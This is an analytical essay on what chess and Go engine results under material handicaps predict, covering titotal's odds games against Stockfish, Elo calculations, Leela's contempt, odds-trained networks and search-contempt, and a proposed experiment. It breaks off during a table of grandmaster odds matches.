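# What capability tests under handicaps and unusual conditions predict

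## What is a handicap test, and what is it taken to show?

A handicap is a disadvantage that one side of a contest, or a system under test, has from the start. The usual handicap in chess is odds, where the stronger player starts without a particular piece, such as the queen in "queen odds". Odds were common in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when masters played amateurs for money, and they served as a rough rating system. A "rook player" needed a master to give rook odds for the game to be fair.

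People now use handicaps to test machines too. In a handicap test of an AI system, testers take away something the system would normally have (a piece, thinking time, software tools, a budget) and record how well it does without it. People usually then use the score as evidence about a situation nobody tested, such as a stronger opponent or a system trained to cope with the handicap. How good that evidence is depends on details of the test, and one amateur's chess experiment illustrates most of them.

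### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, described playing games against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. He put his own rating on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, at about 1100 and Stockfish 14's at 3549. A master has about 2200, and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, had 2853. titotal used the board editor on Lichess, a chess website, to remove some of the engine's pieces, then played against the site's strongest computer opponent from that position.

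| Odds given by the engine | Material, titotal to engine | Result | Rating titotal calls equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 39 to 34 | first draw after about 20 games, first win after about 50 | about 2750 |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | two wins, two losses | about 3549 |
| Queen | 39 to 30 | one loss in ten games | about 3900 |

The material column uses the beginner's count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. He also tried a few games at knight odds and lost all of them badly.

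At queen odds, he tried to avoid gross blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Each even exchange increases the relative value of a lead in material. He started with 30% more material than the engine. With all the bishops and knights gone, he would have 27 points to the engine's 18, or 50% more, and the engine would have few pieces left to set traps with. He lost only one game, by blundering his own queen.

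Rook odds went much worse for titotal than the point count suggests, since a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. He attributes this to the rook sitting in the corner until late in the game. Through the opening and much of the middlegame he was in effect playing Stockfish on level terms, and by the time his extra rook could do anything, the engine had usually won back most of the material. Points are therefore a poor measure of a handicap's size, because when the missing piece would have come into play matters at least as much as its nominal value.

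### What the ratings predict

An Elo rating means something only in relation to other ratings. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *d* points, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 200-point lead gives about 0.76. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. For titotal against Stockfish with all the pieces on the board, *d* = 1100 − 3549 = −2449. Then −*d*/400 is about 6.12, ten to that power is about 1.3 million, and *E* is roughly 1 in 1.3 million. titotal treats this as his chance of winning. Strictly, it is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, but the difference hardly matters when the rating gap is this large. He adds that his real chance is probably even lower, about the chance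 that he stumbles on a bug in the program.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate a rating from a score. A score of S implies a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S)). Adding that difference to the opponent's known rating gives a performance rating, which is the rating at which the actual score would have been expected. The last column of the table shows performance ratings. Scoring half the points against a 3549 engine gives 3549. Scoring 90% gives 382 points more, or 3931, which titotal rounds to 3900. His rook figure looks like a slip, or at least a loose estimate, because a 2% score gives about 2870, and his 2750 corresponds to a score nearer 1%.

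That discrepancy is small compared with the sampling error. If the games at each handicap were independent trials with a fixed chance of winning, a 95% confidence interval for his true winning rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100% at queen odds, and from 7% to 93% at two-bishop odds. The two-bishop interval spans about 900 Elo points. At rook odds he reports no results after his first win, which came at about the fiftieth attempt, so the interval would run from 0.05% to 7%. The games were not independent, however, because he was learning to play at odds as he went along.

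Nine wins in ten at queen odds is far more than 1 in 1.3 million, and luck cannot plausibly explain the difference. But ten games are too few to support a figure like 3900 to within a few hundred points.

### Which Stockfish?

The 3549 rating was also measured under particular conditions. It is within a point of the rating that Graham Banks (2021) posted in *Stockfish 14 64-bit 4CPU Gauntlet for CCRL 40/15* for CCRL, a group of testers who play chess programs against one another. Stockfish 14 received a rating of 3550, give or take 22, from 606 games. It ran on four processors at a pace of 40 moves in 15 minutes, and every opponent was another program.

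titotal's opponent had much less to work with. By his account, level 8 on Lichess gave the engine one second per move and a search depth of 22. The CCRL pace averages 22.5 seconds a move on four processors, so if level 8 used a single processor (as it did in 2021), the rated engine had something like ninety times the processor time, before any allowance for different hardware. The American grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman (2021), in *What is "Stockfish Level 8" on Lichess?*, had asked about exactly this two years before the experiment. Fabian Fichter, who maintains a variant of the program called Fairy-Stockfish, answered that Lichess used his variant for games against people, on one processor thread and, as far as he knew, without the neural network that the main program had by then acquired. Kaufman concluded that in any game slower than about a second per move the engine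 was "giving large time odds". In other words, it was already under a handicap before anyone removed a piece.

A user in the Lichess forum thread *Stockfish is weakened?* said instead that level 8 used Stockfish 14 with its neural network for standard chess, and Fairy-Stockfish only for chess variants. Odds games don't fit clearly into either category, because they follow standard rules but start from a non-standard position. Fichter gave hand-edited positions as one reason to use his Fairy-Stockfish, which makes it the more likely opponent, but Lichess may have changed its set-up by 2023.

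A rough guide in another forum thread, *How strong are the stockfish levels?*, puts level 8 at "2800+" on the scale for human tournament play. If its rating is 2800, titotal's expected score without a handicap rises from 1 in 1.3 million to about 1 in 18,000. His own rating is also uncertain, because an online calculator converted it from his Lichess ratings, which were 1200 at fast games and 1600 at slower ones. The calculation also subtracts a human rating from an engine rating, though humans and engines seldom play each other. These doubts don't change the result at queen odds, where titotal repeated the test with the longer thinking time of the site's analysis board and still won easily. He reports no such check for the bishops or the rook. He also doesn't say how long he spent on his own moves, which matters because his rating doesn't measure how well he plays with unlimited time.

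### How the engine chooses a move

A conventional chess engine has two parts. The search generates the legal moves in a position, the replies to each of them, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. The evaluation gives each position at the end of these lines a number for how good it looks. Writing V(p) for the value of a position p:

- at the limit of the search, V(p) is the evaluation of p;
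- where the engine is to move, V(p) is the highest value among the positions it can reach;
- where the opponent is to move, V(p) is the lowest value among the positions the opponent can reach.

The engine plays the move with the highest value, which is the best move if the opponent replies perfectly. This is called minimax play. Real programs follow the same principle but skip most of the branches to save time. Depth counts single moves by either side, so titotal's "22 moves" means eleven by each player.

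One of his rook-odds games shows how this helps the engine. He had a rook against a knight and an extra pawn. He saw that putting the rook on either of two squares would let the knight attack it and his king together, so he moved it to a third square that looked safe. The engine checked with the knight, forcing his king to a square where a bishop then attacked both king and rook. The sequence from the first check to the capture of the rook is five single moves. A search to depth 22 easily covers such a line, which an 1100 player regularly misses.

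At queen odds, the engine starts without its queen but still evaluates moves by assuming perfect replies. Every move loses on that assumption, so it ranks moves by how bad each one looks against such replies. It does not consider which mistakes an 1100-rated player is likely to make. titotal suspected this, and remarked that a human grandmaster might do better than the engine at odds by steering for positions an amateur finds difficult.

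### What the engine was built for

For most of Stockfish's history, programmers wrote its evaluation by hand, with terms for factors such as material and king safety. Version 12 offered a small neural network as a replacement, and Lichess reported at the time that the network version was more than 100 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the team behind Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, supplied billions of positions for training a later network, and Stockfish 16, released on 30 June 2023, dropped the hand-written evaluation.

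The developers measure progress largely by self-play, in which a program plays against copies or other versions of itself. The Stockfish developers reported that version 14.1 won three times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 14, starting from a book of balanced openings. Since most games at that level are draws, this was a gain of only about 17 Elo points. Such a test detects small improvements against a near-equal opponent from a level position, but it could miss a change that ruins the engine's play when it starts without a queen, because no balanced opening begins that way.

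Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it later encounters. A full board with only one side's queen missing almost never occurs in ordinary chess games, though players do fall a queen behind, usually near the end when the result is no longer in doubt. titotal's games can't show whether this shift hurts Stockfish much, because he had no engine trained for odds games to compare it with.

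The shift affected titotal too, since his rating came from games without a handicap. When he was told that his opponent had no queen, he replaced his normal play with a plan suited to the situation, while the engine used the same search and evaluation as before. Some of the apparent value of a queen may therefore come from knowing how to play with an extra one. He partly acknowledges this when he says a player needs enough understanding of the game to use an advantage in material.

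### From one score to another

We describe a handicap result by its score S, condition C, opponent O and training T. People draw an inference from it in these steps.

1. A system with training T scored S under condition C against opponent O.
2. Some lasting property of the system, or of the handicap, explains that score.
3. The property still holds, and matters as much, when C, O or T changes.
4. So the system will score S′ in the new situation.

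In titotal's queen-odds games, taken from the engine's side, S is about 10%, C is a missing queen and a second per move, O is a single amateur playing for exchanges, and T is whatever development went into an engine meant for level games. "Stockfish at this setting usually loses to titotal at queen odds" stays at step 1. "No chess program could give him a queen and win" changes T, and the ten games hold no information about T at all. The weight falls on the third step, and different claims strain it in different places:

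- Training changes while the handicap and the opponent stay the same. Would titotal still win at queen odds if the engine's developers had trained it for games without a queen? (Developers have since trained such networks, which beat far stronger players than him.)
- The opponent becomes stronger. A score against an 1100 player has to carry some information about an 1800 player or a grandmaster receiving the same odds.
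- Both sides keep all their pieces, but the starting position is one the engine seldom or never met in development. Strength measured from the normal position may or may not survive the move.
- The opponent has a similar rating but plays in an unfamiliar way. A single number for strength says nothing about style.
- The system is a current AI model, and C consists of a fixed budget, a few tools and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and instructions. Those who read the score mostly want to know what the model could do with these limits lifted.
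- Developers train the model on the kind of work it will later do, so that T and the real conditions move closer together and an old score may go out of date.
- The contest is a conflict between people and a stronger AI, which was titotal's reason for running the experiment. Here C, O and T all change together, and so does the game.

### Strength, handicap or forecast

It also matters what the score is supposed to estimate. Suppose a handicap adds a fixed number of rating points H to the weaker player's side. Then, with S now the weaker player's score,

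weaker player's rating + H = stronger player's rating + 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S)).

A set of games gives only S. To solve the equation for any one of the other three quantities, the tester needs values for the remaining two from another source.

The nineteenth-century label "rook player" was an estimate of an amateur's general strength. People knew how strong the master was and how much a rook was worth, so they could infer the amateur's level. The same method gives an absurd answer for Stockfish. A human who lost nine games in ten while giving queen odds to an 1100-rated player would look like a middling club player at best, and nobody believes Stockfish is that weak. Games at smaller odds are more useful for estimating general strength, although they give only a lower bound.

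titotal solved for the worth of the handicap. Taking both ratings as given, his equivalents make a rook worth about 1,650 points to him, two bishops 2,450 and a queen 2,800. But he also quotes a passage in which Larry Kaufman describes something much less stable. Kaufman, at about 2400, reckoned that he broke even giving a knight to students rated 1800, so that the knight was worth 600 points. (The rating at which the side giving the handicap should score 50% is the break-even rating.) Between stronger players he put the knight at around a thousand points. An 1800 player could give one to a 1400, a 1400 to an 1100 and an 1100 to a 900, and among eight-year-olds it was worth perhaps 50 points, since weak players drop pieces all the time and a one-piece lead seldom lasts.

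This and titotal's numbers are hard to reconcile with a fixed H. On Kaufman's scale, an 1100 player gains about 300 points from a knight. Even with a generous 400 for a rook, the Elo formula predicts that titotal would score about one point in every 130,000 games against a 3549 opponent. He won about one in fifty. Perhaps level 8 was much weaker than 3549, or perhaps the formula fails over gaps of two thousand points, where nobody has enough games to check it. Or perhaps Stockfish plays badly when giving odds, in which case much of those 1,650 points reflects the engine's unsuitability for the task and has little to do with the rook. Neither his games nor more of the same kind could separate these explanations. That would take a different engine or a range of opponents.

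Forecasting a future contest is the most demanding use of a handicap test, and the easiest to slip into without noticing. If titotal played the same engine again at the same settings, he should be a clear favourite, because ten games are decent evidence whatever the reason he won. A forecast for any other engine requires a theory of why he won, starting with how much of Stockfish's bad result came from the missing queen and how much from the way its developers built it.

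## Why do ordinary engines play badly at a handicap?

Readers who replied to titotal's post offered two explanations for Stockfish's losses at queen odds. The first was that nobody had trained the engine on games that begin with a queen missing. The second was that Stockfish uses minimax, which assumes the opponent will make the best reply. Against an 1100-rated amateur, it might have done better with exploitative play, which means choosing the best move against the replies that particular opponent is likely to make.

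If the problem is unfamiliarity, training on odds positions should fix it against any opponent. If the problem is minimax play, the engine needs some model of its opponent's mistakes, and it might improve less against someone who makes different ones. Most of the evidence comes from the volunteer developers of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), who adapted their engine for odds games in three stages between 2023 and 2025.

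### Minimax and exploitative play

A post on the Lichess blog, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, introduces the distinction with rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who picks each option at random a third of the time, but that player gains nothing from a predictable opponent either. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. But the opponent may notice and switch to scissors.

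For chess, write *a* for a move by the engine, *b* for the opponent's reply, and V(a, b) for the engine's winning chance after both. Minimax play chooses the move

a* = arg max over a of [ min over b of V(a, b) ],

which is the move whose worst reply does the least damage. Exploitative play chooses

a* = arg max over a of [ Σ over b of P(b | a) · V(a, b) ],

where P(b | a) is the probability that this opponent answers *a* with *b*. Here each reply counts in proportion to how likely it is.

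Suppose an engine that is a queen down has a solid move and a move that sets a trap. The numbers are invented.

| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | How often this opponent plays it | Engine's winning chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | careful | 80% | 1% |
| Solid | careless | 20% | 6% |
| Trap | the one refutation | 70% | 0% |
| Trap | anything else | 30% | 100% |

Minimax compares the worst cases, 1% for the solid move and 0% for the trap, and chooses the solid move. Against this person, the solid move wins 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2% of games, while the trap wins 0.7 × 0% + 0.3 × 100% = 30%. The trap is better if the opponent misses the refutation more than about 2% of the time. The solid move would be right against a strong engine, which would almost never miss it.

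Both moves lose against perfect play, so pure minimax gives no reason to prefer either, and a real engine picks the one that leads to the position it rates as less lost. Kaufman, who had by then joined the Leela odds project, writes in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that the engine ends up with the move that would "last longest against say Stockfish". How long a move would last against Stockfish is a poor guide to how hard a club player would find it to answer.

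### Contempt

Leela's neural network produces two outputs for each position, a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each legal move, which directs the search towards promising moves. The value is the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 2023 the developers added contempt, a setting that makes an engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker than itself.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* describes a method in which the user enters a rating for the players' accuracy and a rating difference between the two sides. The program then uses these to rescale the network's win, draw and loss probabilities. Lower accuracy spreads the results out, because weaker players come back from losing positions more often, and the rating difference shifts the results in favour of the stronger side.

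A simple model shows how such a rescaling can change the choice of move. Let μ be a side's advantage in a position and *s* the unpredictability of the result, and set

win = 1 / (1 + e^((1−μ)/s)), loss = 1 / (1 + e^((1+μ)/s)),

with draws making up the rest. An advantage of 1 then gives a winning chance of exactly 50%, which is also what a score of +1.00 means on the scale the developers introduced with contempt. Any set of three chances fixes μ and *s*. Now suppose that being the stronger player adds 0.8*s*² to μ, so that skill counts for more where the result is less predictable.

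| Engine's choice | Win / draw / loss from the network | Expected score | Win / draw / loss with contempt | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange pieces | 2% / 28% / 70% | 16% | 3% / 39% / 58% | 23% |
| Keep pieces on | 8% / 12% / 80% | 14% | 28% / 25% / 47% | 41% |

Without contempt, the engine exchanges pieces, which leads to a slow loss with some chance of a draw. Adding contempt makes it keep pieces on the board, as a human master giving odds would.

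The first knight-odds bot on Lichess ran an ordinary network with 500 points of contempt (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, 2023). The developers later reduced this to 450 (Leela Chess Zero, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*). When they set up bots for larger handicaps, the best contempt settings were much the same as at knight odds (Leela Chess Zero, *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*). They inferred that contempt mainly had to produce a reasonable opening and prevent forced exchanges, whatever the size of the handicap.

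Contempt is only a partial version of exploitative play, because it changes V in the formula but not P(b | a). The policy still proposes the replies a strong player would make, and the search still looks for the best of them. The developers advised users to search at least 10,000 nodes (positions) per move, because with fewer the unaltered policy would mostly determine the move. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* adds that a low accuracy rating doesn't weaken the search, which still finds tactics well beyond that level.

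The ratings were also inaccurate at first. Users of the 2023 version had to enter 2750 and 2550 to simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player, and settings below 2200 made no sense. The next version extended the range down to 1500, which is still well above titotal's 1100.

### The missing bishops

The best evidence that unfamiliarity matters is that contempt worked tolerably well with some pieces missing and badly with others. In the developers' 2023 tests, an ordinary network with contempt played reasonably with up to a rook and a knight missing, but poorly without its bishops. The Leela Chess Zero post on the piece-odds challenge later reported that the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence left.

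A bishop always stays on squares of one colour. If a player has no dark-squared bishop, the pawns have to do more to guard the dark squares, and a pawn structure that suits a full set of pieces may leave many of those squares weak. In a normal game, a bishop usually leaves the board through an exchange, and the players can then adjust their pawns. At bishop odds, the weakness is there from the first move, while the rest of the position looks like an ordinary starting position.

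The network's input includes the location of every piece, so a lack of information doesn't explain its poor play. More likely, positions with an undisturbed set of pawns nearly always had bishops in the training games, so the network could learn to evaluate such positions largely by the pawns without being penalised.

Minimax play can't explain this failure, because Leela used the same search and the same kind of contempt whichever piece was missing, and the opponent was no less fallible. The size of the handicap doesn't explain it either, since a rook and a knight are worth 8 points on the beginner's count and two bishops are worth only 6. However, the evidence is thin, because the developers were describing how the play looked and published no scores comparing play with and without bishops.

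The bishops suggest that an engine can handle most positions with missing pieces and still misjudge an otherwise full army with one piece missing. This weakens one objection to the unfamiliarity explanation, that engines evaluate positions with missing queens and rooks all the time. Every search does include lines in which one side blunders a piece, and the engine has to evaluate those at least well enough to avoid them. But those positions mostly arise in the middle of the game, with pieces developed and pawns moved.

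titotal's own results fit the pattern, though only loosely. He scored 50% at two-bishop odds and about 2% at rook odds, which is a gap of some 680 Elo points. Leela's developers later estimated the bishop pair at 7.0 points of difficulty and the rook at 4.6, with each point worth about 70 Elo, so on their scale the gap should be about 170. Perhaps Stockfish also plays unusually badly without its bishops. But titotal played only four games at two-bishop odds, and the developers' scale comes from a different engine, so his explanation that the rook starts out of play in the corner remains just as good.

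### Odds networks

In 2024 volunteers began to produce odds networks, which are neural networks trained further on games with pieces missing. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) announced the first that November. It was an existing Leela network trained further only on knight-odds games, in which Leela with contempt played a knight down against an engine that imitates strong human players.

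A year later, Kaufman and Kolby McGowan, who generated some of the training games, gave more details about how the networks were trained when they answered questions in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The imitators were networks trained on human games to predict what a person would play. The group first used existing ones, such as Maia 1900 and Maia 2200, and later made its own. Early odds networks needed about 100,000 games, and later ones needed 400,000 or 500,000. Kaufman thought that training from scratch would take millions but might eventually produce a stronger network.

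McGowan stressed that the two sides must never swap colours. If the side giving odds always has White, the network learns how to play a piece down as White and how humans play as Black. During a game, its policy for Black's moves then predicts what a person would do, and the search can look for moves that people tend to miss. A reader commenting on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* adds, with some uncertainty, that the bots never consult Maia during a game, so whatever they have learned about human mistakes is in the odds network itself.

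Because the network's colours are fixed, Leela can give odds as Black only with a modified program that swaps the colours before the network evaluates the position. The network for queen odds rates its own starting position, with the queen missing, as equal. That rating is reasonable given that it won about as often as it lost against the imitators, but it makes the network useless for analysing ordinary chess.

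Kaufman calls the odds networks "much stronger" than Leela with its contempt setting, and Marcogio9 reports that the first one won an informal match against a grandmaster. But their training is hard to interpret as evidence about causes because it changes two things at once. The network trains on hundreds of thousands of games with a piece missing, which addresses unfamiliarity, and it also trains against an opponent who makes human mistakes. Its policy for that opponent approximates P(b | a), and its value reflects results against that opponent, so the network learns both parts of the exploitative formula along with the odds positions.

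Networks trained at one handicap can also play well at others, which offers a small clue to why ordinary engines play badly. The network trained at knight odds soon went into all four of Leela's odds bots, including the queen-odds bot. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that the bot that gives a queen for a knight uses a network trained at rook odds, yet it scored over 86% in its first 300 blitz games of a challenge taken up largely by master-level players. Familiarity with the exact starting position therefore can't be essential. The networks may have carried over knowledge of human mistakes, or a general ability to play with less material, which knight-odds and rook-odds games also teach. The transfer wasn't complete, since volunteers later trained a separate queen-odds network.

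### Why more search made Leela worse

Engines normally play better the more positions they search, but the odds bots improved only up to a point and then got worse. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, puts the peak at about 800 nodes a move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

Leela doesn't search every reply to a fixed depth. It builds a tree of positions by running through it thousands of times, and each run adds one node. At every position on the way down, the search follows the move with the highest total Q + U. Q is the average value of the runs that have gone through that move so far. U is a bonus for moves it has tried less often:

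U(a) = c · P(a) · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + visits to a),

where P(a) is the policy's probability for the move and *c* is a constant. Early on, U dominates and the runs roughly follow the policy. As visits accumulate, U shrinks and Q takes over.

The search applies the same rule at the opponent's turns, with values taken from the opponent's side. In the example above, suppose the policy gives the trap's refutation a probability of 70%. After ten runs, perhaps seven have gone through the refutation and three through other replies, so the trap's average value is about 30%. By then the refutation has a much higher value for the opponent than the other replies, so almost every later run goes through it. After 10,000 runs, all but a handful may have gone through the refutation. The trap's average falls to nearly zero, and the engine returns to the solid move. More search has therefore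 changed the engine's play from something close to exploitative to minimax.

Kaufman gives the same explanation. The bots did well against people because they didn't search much deeper than a person was likely to see, so they didn't reject moves that only an engine would refute. A low node limit was a crude way to keep those refutations out of the search, but it also limited how well the engine could work out its own moves, and 800 nodes is very little at queen odds.

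### Search-contempt

Joshi's remedy limits the search for the opponent only. It has one new parameter, the number of visits after which the opponent's choices stop improving, which we call *n*. The search works like this:

1. At positions where the engine is to move, it uses the standard rule throughout.
2. At positions where the opponent is to move, it also uses the standard rule for the first *n* visits.
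3. At the *n*th visit it stores how many times it has tried each reply, and freezes those counts.
4. On every later visit it picks a reply at random in proportion to the frozen counts. A reply that had 3 of the first 10 visits gets about 30% of all later ones, however good or bad it turns out to be.

In the example, the trap still has a value of about 30% after 10,000 runs, and the search uses the extra runs to work out how to win if the opponent falls for it. If *n* is infinite, the method is the same as the standard search.

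Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Nodes searched per move | Win rate, standard search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

If we read these percentages as scores and convert them to Elo, search-contempt added about 110 points at 100 nodes, 160 at 800 and 450 at 20,000. The gap widens with more search, as we would expect if the opponent's ever-improving replies weakened the standard version. Joshi doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games, so we can't put error bars on the figures, though the drop from 35% to 25% agrees with what Kaufman found when he tuned the bots.

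The gain was smaller against people. Joshi reports about 150 Elo points for the bots' online games, whereas the table implies a gain of about 365 from the best result with standard search to the best with search-contempt. Perhaps a fixed program makes more predictable mistakes than many different human players do. The online bots may also have searched fewer nodes than the engine did in the table's best row.

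The method also makes the engine take risks. Joshi gives an example from a game of ordinary chess that Leela played against itself with *n* set to 5. In a level position, the standard search chose a quiet rook move. Search-contempt instead advanced a pawn, because the network's initial evaluation of the resulting position was about equal. The real value was −0.82, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. An opponent who relied only on the initial evaluation would have gone wrong, but a stronger one would have been winning.

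By the end of 2025 the developers had modified the method to reduce such blunders. According to McGowan, the search now divides its nodes between the standard rule and sampling from the frozen replies, and the share of sampling rises as the search goes on. He also says that with enough search the engine still "refutes itself" and stops setting traps. So the steady improvement in Joshi's table may not continue far beyond 20,000 nodes in the current version.

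Search-contempt comes closest here to testing minimax play on its own, because it changes the search and apparently leaves the network unchanged. But its frozen replies come mostly from the policy, and they resemble a person's replies only because the odds network learned from imitations of people. With an ordinary network, freezing the search early would produce replies like Leela's after a short search, with different mistakes from a person's. It is unknown how much of the 150 points would remain with an ordinary network.

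### Playing on when behind: SAI

Research on Go points to a further problem that neither of the original explanations mentions. An engine that maximises its chance of winning has trouble telling its moves apart once that chance is close to zero. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, built a program for Go on a small 9×9 board to deal with this. Go ends with a count of points, and White receives a fixed bonus, called komi, for moving second. SAI's network estimates the chance of winning for every possible size of bonus. In a position *s*, with *x* bonus points for the player to move, the chance is

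σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x))).

Here α is the network's estimate of the player's lead on the board, in points, and β measures how certain that estimate is.

Suppose the program is 10 points behind and β is 1. Its winning chance is about 0.005%. A good move that recovers one point raises it to about 0.012%, a difference that errors in the network's estimates would easily hide. If the program instead calculates as though it had 9 bonus points, the same move raises its calculated chance from 27% to 50%, so the good move stands out. SAI does something similar, but averages the winning chance over a range of imagined bonuses. A parameter λ sets how far the range extends, from no bonus at λ = 0 to a bonus that would make the game even at λ = 1.

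SAI also had to learn what lopsided positions are worth. It trained through self-play, and for every two complete games it played one that branched off from a random position in an earlier game. The komi in the new game was adjusted to give both sides an equal chance of winning. SAI therefore practised on boards where one side was far ahead without playing a weaker opponent.

To test it, the researchers took three strong versions of the network and a much weaker one, which they judged to be better than a strong amateur but below professional level. The strong versions won 97% of level games against the weak one. They won 84% when they gave away 4 points, 64% at 6 points and 16% at 8. In a separate test with a much harsher handicap, the weak network started with two stones on the board and the strong one got back only 6 points in komi. Two of the three strong versions won less than 5% of these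 games with λ at 0. With λ at 0.5 they won 12% and 22.5%. The third, which had won more games with λ at 0, showed no clear change. Setting λ to 1 improved none of them further, and at less extreme handicaps the effect of raising λ was inconsistent.

So a program can sometimes play better by evaluating the position as if it were less far behind, even without a model of its opponent's mistakes. This complicates the chess results, because Leela's network also expresses its evaluation as chances of winning, drawing and losing, and at queen odds those chances should differ almost as little from move to move. Contempt makes the evaluation more optimistic, so it may have helped partly by making the moves distinguishable again, whoever the opponent was. Stockfish evaluates positions on a scale of pawns and is probably less affected.

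### How far have the causes been separated?

The systems described so far differ in two ways, namely whether the network had trained on lopsided positions and whether any part of the program represented a weaker opponent.

| | No model of a weaker opponent | Some model of a weaker opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Not trained at odds** | Stockfish in titotal's games | Leela with contempt (2023) |
| **Trained at odds** | No chess engine described here; SAI in Go | Odds networks (2024), with search-contempt from 2025 |

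Each explanation has some support. Contempt let an ordinary network give odds well without special training, so unfamiliarity wasn't the whole problem. But the same network still played badly without its bishops, even with contempt switched on, which minimax play alone can't explain. Search-contempt later brought a large gain to networks already trained on odds positions. Nobody has measured how much training at odds would help by itself in chess, because every odds network also learned from an opponent that imitates people.

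One reviewer who came back to titotal's post after the odds bots appeared had predicted that the lack of exploitative play would matter more. After reading the developers' posts, the reviewer was undecided and took the unfamiliarity explanation more seriously because of the bishops. That seems right to us. We still guess that minimax play accounts for more of Stockfish's weakness at queen odds, since changing the search alone was worth 150 points or more, but we don't know how large the other effects are.

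Kaufman has described a skill that fits neither explanation exactly. In the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he argued that a side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, engines included, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. An engine could learn this without meeting a human-like opponent. He also said that the odds bots do far better than any normal engine at giving odds to programs trained on human games. Those programs are the kind of opponent the odds networks trained against, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage is general technique.

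The two causes are easily mixed, as in the Go program KataGo. Its developer, who posts as lightvector, explained in the forum thread *KataGo new run* that in training for handicap games, the weaker side gets less search but always tries to play its best. The network is told which side is weaker, so the stronger side learns to set problems for an opponent that calculates less, which models a weaker opponent but not a human one.

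A two-by-two experiment could separate the causes, using two versions of the same ordinary Leela network. One would stay unchanged, and the other would train further on games with missing pieces, played between two equally strong copies of itself. When one side starts without a queen, the trainers could remove pieces of similar total value from the other side, much as SAI adjusted the komi. The network would then train on positions without a queen that it could still win. In plain queen-odds games, the side without a queen would lose nearly every time, so the network would learn little from the results.

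Each network would then play both with and without an opponent model. The model would be a separate network, trained on human games, that supplies the opponent's replies in fixed proportions during the search. Without it, the engine would use standard search with no contempt. This would keep the opponent model out of the odds training, whereas the existing bots combine the two. The experimenters would have to find the best number of nodes for each of the four combinations, because Leela's results at queen odds depended heavily on that number. The opponents could be people at several ratings, along with a program that imitates human play and had no part in the training or the search.

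The resulting strengths, in Elo points, are E₀₀ with neither change, E₁₀ with training alone, E₀₁ with the opponent model alone and E₁₁ with both. The effect of unfamiliarity is E₁₀ − E₀₀, and the effect of minimax play is E₀₁ − E₀₀. The quantity E₁₁ − E₁₀ − E₀₁ + E₀₀ is positive if the two changes together add more than the sum of their separate gains. It might well be positive, because predicting the opponent's mistakes is of limited use to an engine that misjudges the positions those mistakes lead to.

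Repeating the games at bishop odds would be a useful check, since training alone should help most there. Games against a strong engine limited to a few nodes would show whether the benefit of the opponent model depends specifically on human mistakes. With 1,000 games for each combination and scores not too far from 50%, the 95% margin on the combined effect would be about 43 Elo points either way, which is small enough to detect an effect as large as Joshi's 150 points.

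## Do results at a handicap predict results against stronger players?

Suppose an engine has done well at knight odds against club players, and its developers want to know how it would do against grandmasters. They can calculate a performance rating from those games and treat it as the break-even rating for that handicap, meaning that players rated above it should win on average. Only the opponents change, so this is a fairly modest inference. The method ranks opponents and handicaps by difficulty reasonably well, but its ratings can be wrong by hundreds of points.

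Most ratings in this section are on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, where a typical international master is rated about 2400 and a grandmaster at least 2500. A time limit of 3+2 gives each player three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Games at 3+2 are called blitz, those at 15+10 rapid and those at 60+30 classical. Leela's odds bots move in a second or two at any of these limits, so in practice the limit constrains only the human.

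### Odds matches from 2020 to 2026

The results below are from the engine's side. Leela used contempt against Navara and odds networks in all the later matches.

| Date | Engine | Handicap | Time limit | Opponent | Won, drawn, lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Komodo | knight | rapid | David Smerdon | 1, 0, 5 | 17% |
| before Nov 2024 | Komodo Dragon | knight | rapid | grandmasters, three matches | 3, 8, 10 | 33% |
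| Mar 2024 | Leela | knight | 3+2 and other fast limits | David Navara | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| autumn 2024 | Leela | knight | 15+10 | Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Dec 2024 | Leela | knight | 3+2 and other fast limits | Awonder Liang | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Jan 2025 | Leela | knight | 60+30 | Joel Benjamin | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Jan 2025 | Leela | knight | 3+2 | Fabiano Caruana | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
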